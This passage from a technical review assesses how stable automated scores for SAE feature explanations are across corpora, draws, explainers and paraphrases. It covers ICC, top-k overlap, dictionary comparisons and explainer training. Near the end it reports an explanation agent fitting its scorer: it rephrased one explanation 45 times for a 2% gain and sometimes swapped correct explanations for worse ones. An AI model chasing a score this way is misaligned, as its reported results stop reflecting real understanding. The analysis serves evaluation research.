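The most direct evidence comes from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a study from July 2026. The researchers took one SAE for Pythia 160M and one for Apertus 8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and varied one part of the pipeline at a time:

- **Corpus:** the Pile, a cleaned web collection called C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- **Draw:** five random sets of ten contexts from each feature's 100 strongest, with a new explanation for each set.
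- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original explanation or one of three rewordings.

Each condition covered 100 to 267 features, and Gemini Flash did all the scoring. For each source of variation, the researchers computed the intraclass correlation (ICC) from the variance between features and the variance within each feature's scores:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

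The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the pipeline changes, and about 0 if a feature's scores vary as much as those of unrelated features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The study treats values under 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good.

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
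| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable, averaging 0.52 over these rows, compared with 0.36 for simulation and 0.19 for fuzzing. But no score was reliable when the draw changed, although fuzzing did best in that case. The corpus rows are harder to interpret, because a feature for source code should score differently on Wikipedia.

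People who only want the best-explained features need the top of the ranking to be stable. The study measures this with the Jaccard overlap of two top-$k$ lists, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The lift is this overlap divided by the overlap expected from random lists, $k/(2N-k)$ for $N$ features. For example, with 250 features, two top-ten lists that share five features have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. Random lists would have an overlap of about 0.02, so the lift is about 16.

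When only the wording changed, about nine of the top ten features for detection stayed in the top ten. When the draw changed, the lift for simulation was no better than chance, at 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus. A good ICC doesn't guarantee a stable top ten. For detection on Pythia, the two explainers had an ICC of 0.75 but a lift of 2.6, which means their top tens shared only one feature.

The study recommends a stability check with two thresholds, an ICC of at least 0.5 and a lift of at least 2. The lift threshold is very lenient, because with 250 features, two top-ten lists meet it if they share a single feature.

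### How far these results generalise

The low values seem to be partly due to this particular set-up. Each detection test had ten activating and ten non-activating contexts, so changing one answer moved the score by 0.05. Within each draw, the features' detection scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06, so a typical feature's score was about one answer away from the average.

Detection scores in Paulo and colleagues' tests varied about three times as much, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. At the noise level calculated earlier for 20 contexts, 0.097, the expected ICC for such features would be

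$$\frac{0.16^2}{0.16^2 + 0.097^2} \approx 0.73$$

A longer test would also help. If the noise comes from independent contexts, a test $m$ times as long raises a reliability of $R$ to

$$R_m = \frac{mR}{1+(m-1)R}$$

With 200 test contexts instead of 20, detection's ICC across draws would rise from 0.18 to about 0.68 on Pythia and from 0.07 to about 0.43 on Apertus. These estimates are optimistic, because each draw also used a new explanation, and adding test contexts doesn't remove differences between explanations.

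The simulation results are the strangest. The average scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. A random draw should hardly change an average over so many features, and the draws shouldn't rank in the same order on two different models. One possible cause is a shared random seed that gave every feature contexts of the same ranks in each draw. The ICC used for draws counts such shared shifts as noise, but removing them would raise it to only about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus.

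The study describes simulation as predicting an activation for every token, but the prompt in its appendix asks for one number per text. If the researchers used that prompt, the score measured how well the scorer ranked whole contexts by activation strength, and each correlation came from only 20 pairs of numbers. Correlations between unrelated lists of that length have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19}$, or 0.23. The features' simulation scores within each draw had standard deviations between 0.21 and 0.35, so much of that variation could be chance.

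Fuzzing scores averaged only 0.51 to 0.57 in every condition, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Such scores contain little signal that could stay stable under paraphrase, so the ICCs of 0.24 and 0.27 don't show that fuzzing in general depends on wording. It is also unclear which version of the test the researchers ran, as the section on fuzzing explained.

Chen's fuzzing scores were much more stable when only the marks on the negatives changed. For the same GPT-2 features, the rank correlation between scores before and after the change was 0.95 with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 0.87 with Gemma 3 27B. This is an easier test than a new draw, because the explanations and the positives stayed the same.

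Scores on Chen's two simulation test sets, Neuronpedia's snippets and new web text, had a rank correlation of 0.73 over 49 features. Splitting each set in half gave reliability ceilings of 0.93 and 0.89, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the lower correlation between the sets. If the scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution, about six of the ten best features on one set would also be among the ten best on the other. That is enough agreement for finding candidates to examine, but not for publishing an exact order.

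The two studies are compatible. Chen kept each explanation fixed and had the scorer make hundreds of token predictions per feature, while each draw in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* changed both the explanation and the test, which was very small. But Chen's result covers only one scorer and one SAE, so it doesn't show that simulation rankings are usually this stable.

### Comparing dictionaries

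A dictionary's average score can be reliable even if the ranking of its features is not. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across all five draws, although the ICC was only 0.18.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests whether such averages reflect the type of SAE or the pipeline. It compares three types: a standard SAE, a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the largest activations across a batch of tokens, and a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size. A statistical model divides the variance in scores among the corpus, the draw, the explainer, the paraphrase and the type of SAE. The type of SAE accounts for 0% to 3% of the variance, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounts for 15%. For simulation, the corpus and the draw together account for more than 85% on both models.

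These percentages are shares of the variance assigned to the five factors, not of all variance in the scores, because they add up to about 100% without including differences between features or unexplained noise. The main result also compares the sum of four pipeline factors with a single factor for architecture, so the pipeline total could be larger even if each pipeline choice had only a modest effect.

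The average scores support the study's warning better than the percentages do. On Apertus, the BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.70 on detection and the other two averaged 0.62. The study describes all the Apertus differences as small, but this gap is at least half a standard deviation, a medium effect on the study's scale. However, the BatchTopK dictionary also averaged 0.62 in another of the study's experiments, which used the same corpus and explainer, so something other than SAE type can produce a gap this large.

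The filter on features could affect comparisons between dictionaries. Requiring ten activating contexts, instead of at least one, removed about half of the Apertus features. Because dictionaries differ in how many rare features they contain, the same filter can remove different kinds of features from each. A fair comparison needs to report how many features the filter removed and, ideally, match the remaining ones by frequency.

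Paulo and colleagues reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for a dictionary of 131,000 features and 0.73 for one of 16,000, both for Gemma 2 9B. Chen tried to reproduce this comparison, using Llama 3.1 70B to score nearly 200 features from each dictionary. The larger dictionary scored 0.025 lower on average, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.056 to 0.008. Removing the construction cues changed the gap by only 0.004. The text, explanations and type of average differed from the original, so this is not an exact replication, but it shows that a lead of 0.03 may disappear when the pipeline changes.

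Sampling error alone makes such a gap hard to measure. The standard error of the difference between two averages is about 1.4 times a single average's standard error, calculated in the section on costs. At 100 contexts per feature, that is about 0.017 with 200 features from each dictionary and 0.007 with 1,000. A gap of 0.03 is less than two standard errors in the smaller test and about four in the larger one. Adding features doesn't correct for differences in corpus, filters or scorer between the two runs.

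### Choosing among explanations of one feature

Two explanations of the same feature can share a scorer and a set of contexts, which removes much of the noise. Suppose that one explanation gives the right answer on 10% of contexts where the other is wrong, and the reverse happens on 5%. The true difference in accuracy is 0.05. On $n$ shared contexts, the standard error of the measured difference is

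$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 + 0.05 - 0.05^2}{n}}$$

With about 240 shared contexts, the difference in accuracy is twice its standard error. If the explanations were scored on separate contexts and had accuracies of around 0.75, each would need about 600 contexts to reach the same ratio.

Chen's test was much smaller, covering 105 Neuronpedia explanations of 49 features, most of which had two explanations. The explanation that scored best on the stored snippets also scored best on the new web text for 36 of the 49 features (73%), compared with about 48% expected by chance. But the best explanation differed between two halves of the same test set 25% to 31% of the time, about as often as it did between halves of different sets. With ten windows per feature in the new text, the test couldn't show whether changing the text affected which explanation scored best.

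Averages over features are again easier to compare. Explanations by GPT-4o mini scored higher on average than those by GPT-3.5 Turbo, by 0.098 on the snippets and 0.062 on the new text, though the difference on the new text could be due to chance.

Trying many explanations and keeping the best also tends to inflate the winner's score. If all candidates are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors, the winner's score will on average be too high by 0.6 standard errors with two candidates, 1.3 with six and 2.2 with 45. With a standard error of 0.04, the best of 45 would score about 0.09 too high. Scoring every candidate on the same contexts makes the errors less independent, but the winner may then fit those contexts better than others. In either case, its final score should come from new contexts.

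### Training an explainer on activations

*SAEExplainer*, from June 2026, turns this kind of selection into a training method. An explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels from the features' directions. It then proposes six explanations for each new feature, and another language model writes four texts to fit each explanation. The reward for an explanation is the highest activation that any of its four texts produces. The explainer learns to prefer explanations with higher rewards, and the researchers repeat the process once with the improved explainer.

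On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, 46% of texts written from the trained explainer's descriptions activated the feature at more than half of its recorded maximum, compared with 39% for GPT-5's explanations and 21% for Neuronpedia's default ones. This gain is unsurprising because the test is close to the training reward. The output test is better evidence because training did not reward it directly. In that test, a judge reads an explanation and picks from three options the text produced by amplifying the feature it describes. The trained explainer scored 71%, while GPT-5 and Neuronpedia's default both scored 63%.

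The explanations also became more distinctive. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and measured what share had explanations among the 10% most similar. It was 16% for Neuronpedia's explanations and 4% for the trained explainer's.

But the reward, like other tests on generated text, can't penalise an explanation that is too narrow and often fails to penalise one that is too broad. Taking the highest of four activations makes broad explanations even harder to detect. If 30% of the texts written for "the word *stop*" happen to include a suitable negation, the probability that at least one of four texts activates the feature is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 0.76.

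When the researchers strengthened the optimisation by increasing the number of candidates per feature from two to six and then ten, more of the resulting texts activated the feature, but the output score fell each time. They suggest that selecting for the highest activation narrows the explanation's meaning. The study doesn't report simulation, detection or fuzzing scores, so it is unclear whether these explanations also predict ordinary activity better.

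### Better explanations or a better fit to the test?

Parkhamchuk and Payne let an agent see its own scores while it revised explanations, and compared it with Delphi and with human experts on 27 features of Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the automatic explaining and all the scoring. Their headline figures, 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, mix two measures. The experts' figure is their detection score, while the other two are averages over three scores. The like-for-like results are:

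| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts still came last. Their explanations may really have predicted activity less well, but Parkhamchuk and Payne prefer the interpretation that the experts described the features more accurately, including weak activations and exceptions, and the scorer couldn't apply the extra detail.

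One feature strongly supports their reading. Delphi's explanation was the phrase "so far", and scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Any text that matches Delphi's explanation also matches the expert's, so if the scorer applies the expert's explanation correctly, it can't miss more activating contexts than it would with Delphi's. The two extra phrases are too rare in ordinary text to cause many false alarms. The low score was therefore almost certainly due to scoring errors.

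Other cases are less clear. The expert wrote that another feature anticipates a next word related to applications. This explanation scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Detection tests what activates a feature, so it was the wrong test for a claim about the next word. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, however, human explanations scored about as well as a language model's on detection and fuzzing. The experts compared with Delphi were writing to satisfy five criteria, including clear boundaries and effects on the output, which may have led to wording that suits people better than a scorer.

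Parkhamchuk and Payne also take the results as weak evidence that the features themselves limit how high their explanations can score. The experts' low scores don't support this well, because a scorer that misapplies good explanations would produce them too. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached the limit. Better evidence is that even the best score for each feature averaged 92% for features concentrated on one token but 77% for the most diffuse ones.

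A score can change how the agent investigates a feature. On one feature, the agent tested four hypotheses and then rephrased its explanation 45 times trying to gain 2%, without investigating further. It rarely used its tool for changing a feature's activation, because what it learned about the output didn't raise detection or fuzzing scores. In several runs it found a correct explanation and later replaced it with a worse one.

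To tell the two readings apart, researchers could score the final explanations with fresh contexts, hard negatives and a scorer that was not used in the search. They could also test people with the design from the human evaluation in *SAEExplainer*, where annotators see an explanation and two similar texts and choose which one activates the feature. A better explanation should help on all of these tests, while one that only fits the original scorer should lose most of its advantage.

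### What to report with a score

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a minimum checklist, and Chen proposes checks on how the test items are built. Neither list covers everything that can move a score. The checklist leaves out the scorer, for instance, which the study never varied. The table combines both lists with the random baselines that Korznikov and colleagues recommend and adds the details needed to interpret the results above:

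| Item | What to report | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and type of text | *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* |
| Windows | Length, random offsets and use of the start-of-text token | Chen, except length |
| Features | Number tested, selection method and number removed by filters | Added |
| Contexts | Number of activating contexts and how the sampler chose them | *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* |
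| Negatives | Number, source and, for fuzzing, marks matched to the positives | Chen for the marks |
| Explainer | Model and version | *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* |
| Scorer | Model, version, full prompt and share of unreadable replies | Added |
| Measure | Exact formula, hit rate, false-alarm rate and feature frequency | Added |
| Simulation | Credit within contexts as well as the total | Chen |
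| Controls | Best explanation-free rule and a shuffled explanation, on the same items | Chen |
| New types of SAE | Scores for partly random dictionaries trained in the same way | Korznikov and colleagues |
| Stability | Number of draws, with the ICC or top-$k$ overlap | *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* |
| Search | Number of candidate explanations and the winner's score on fresh contexts | Added |
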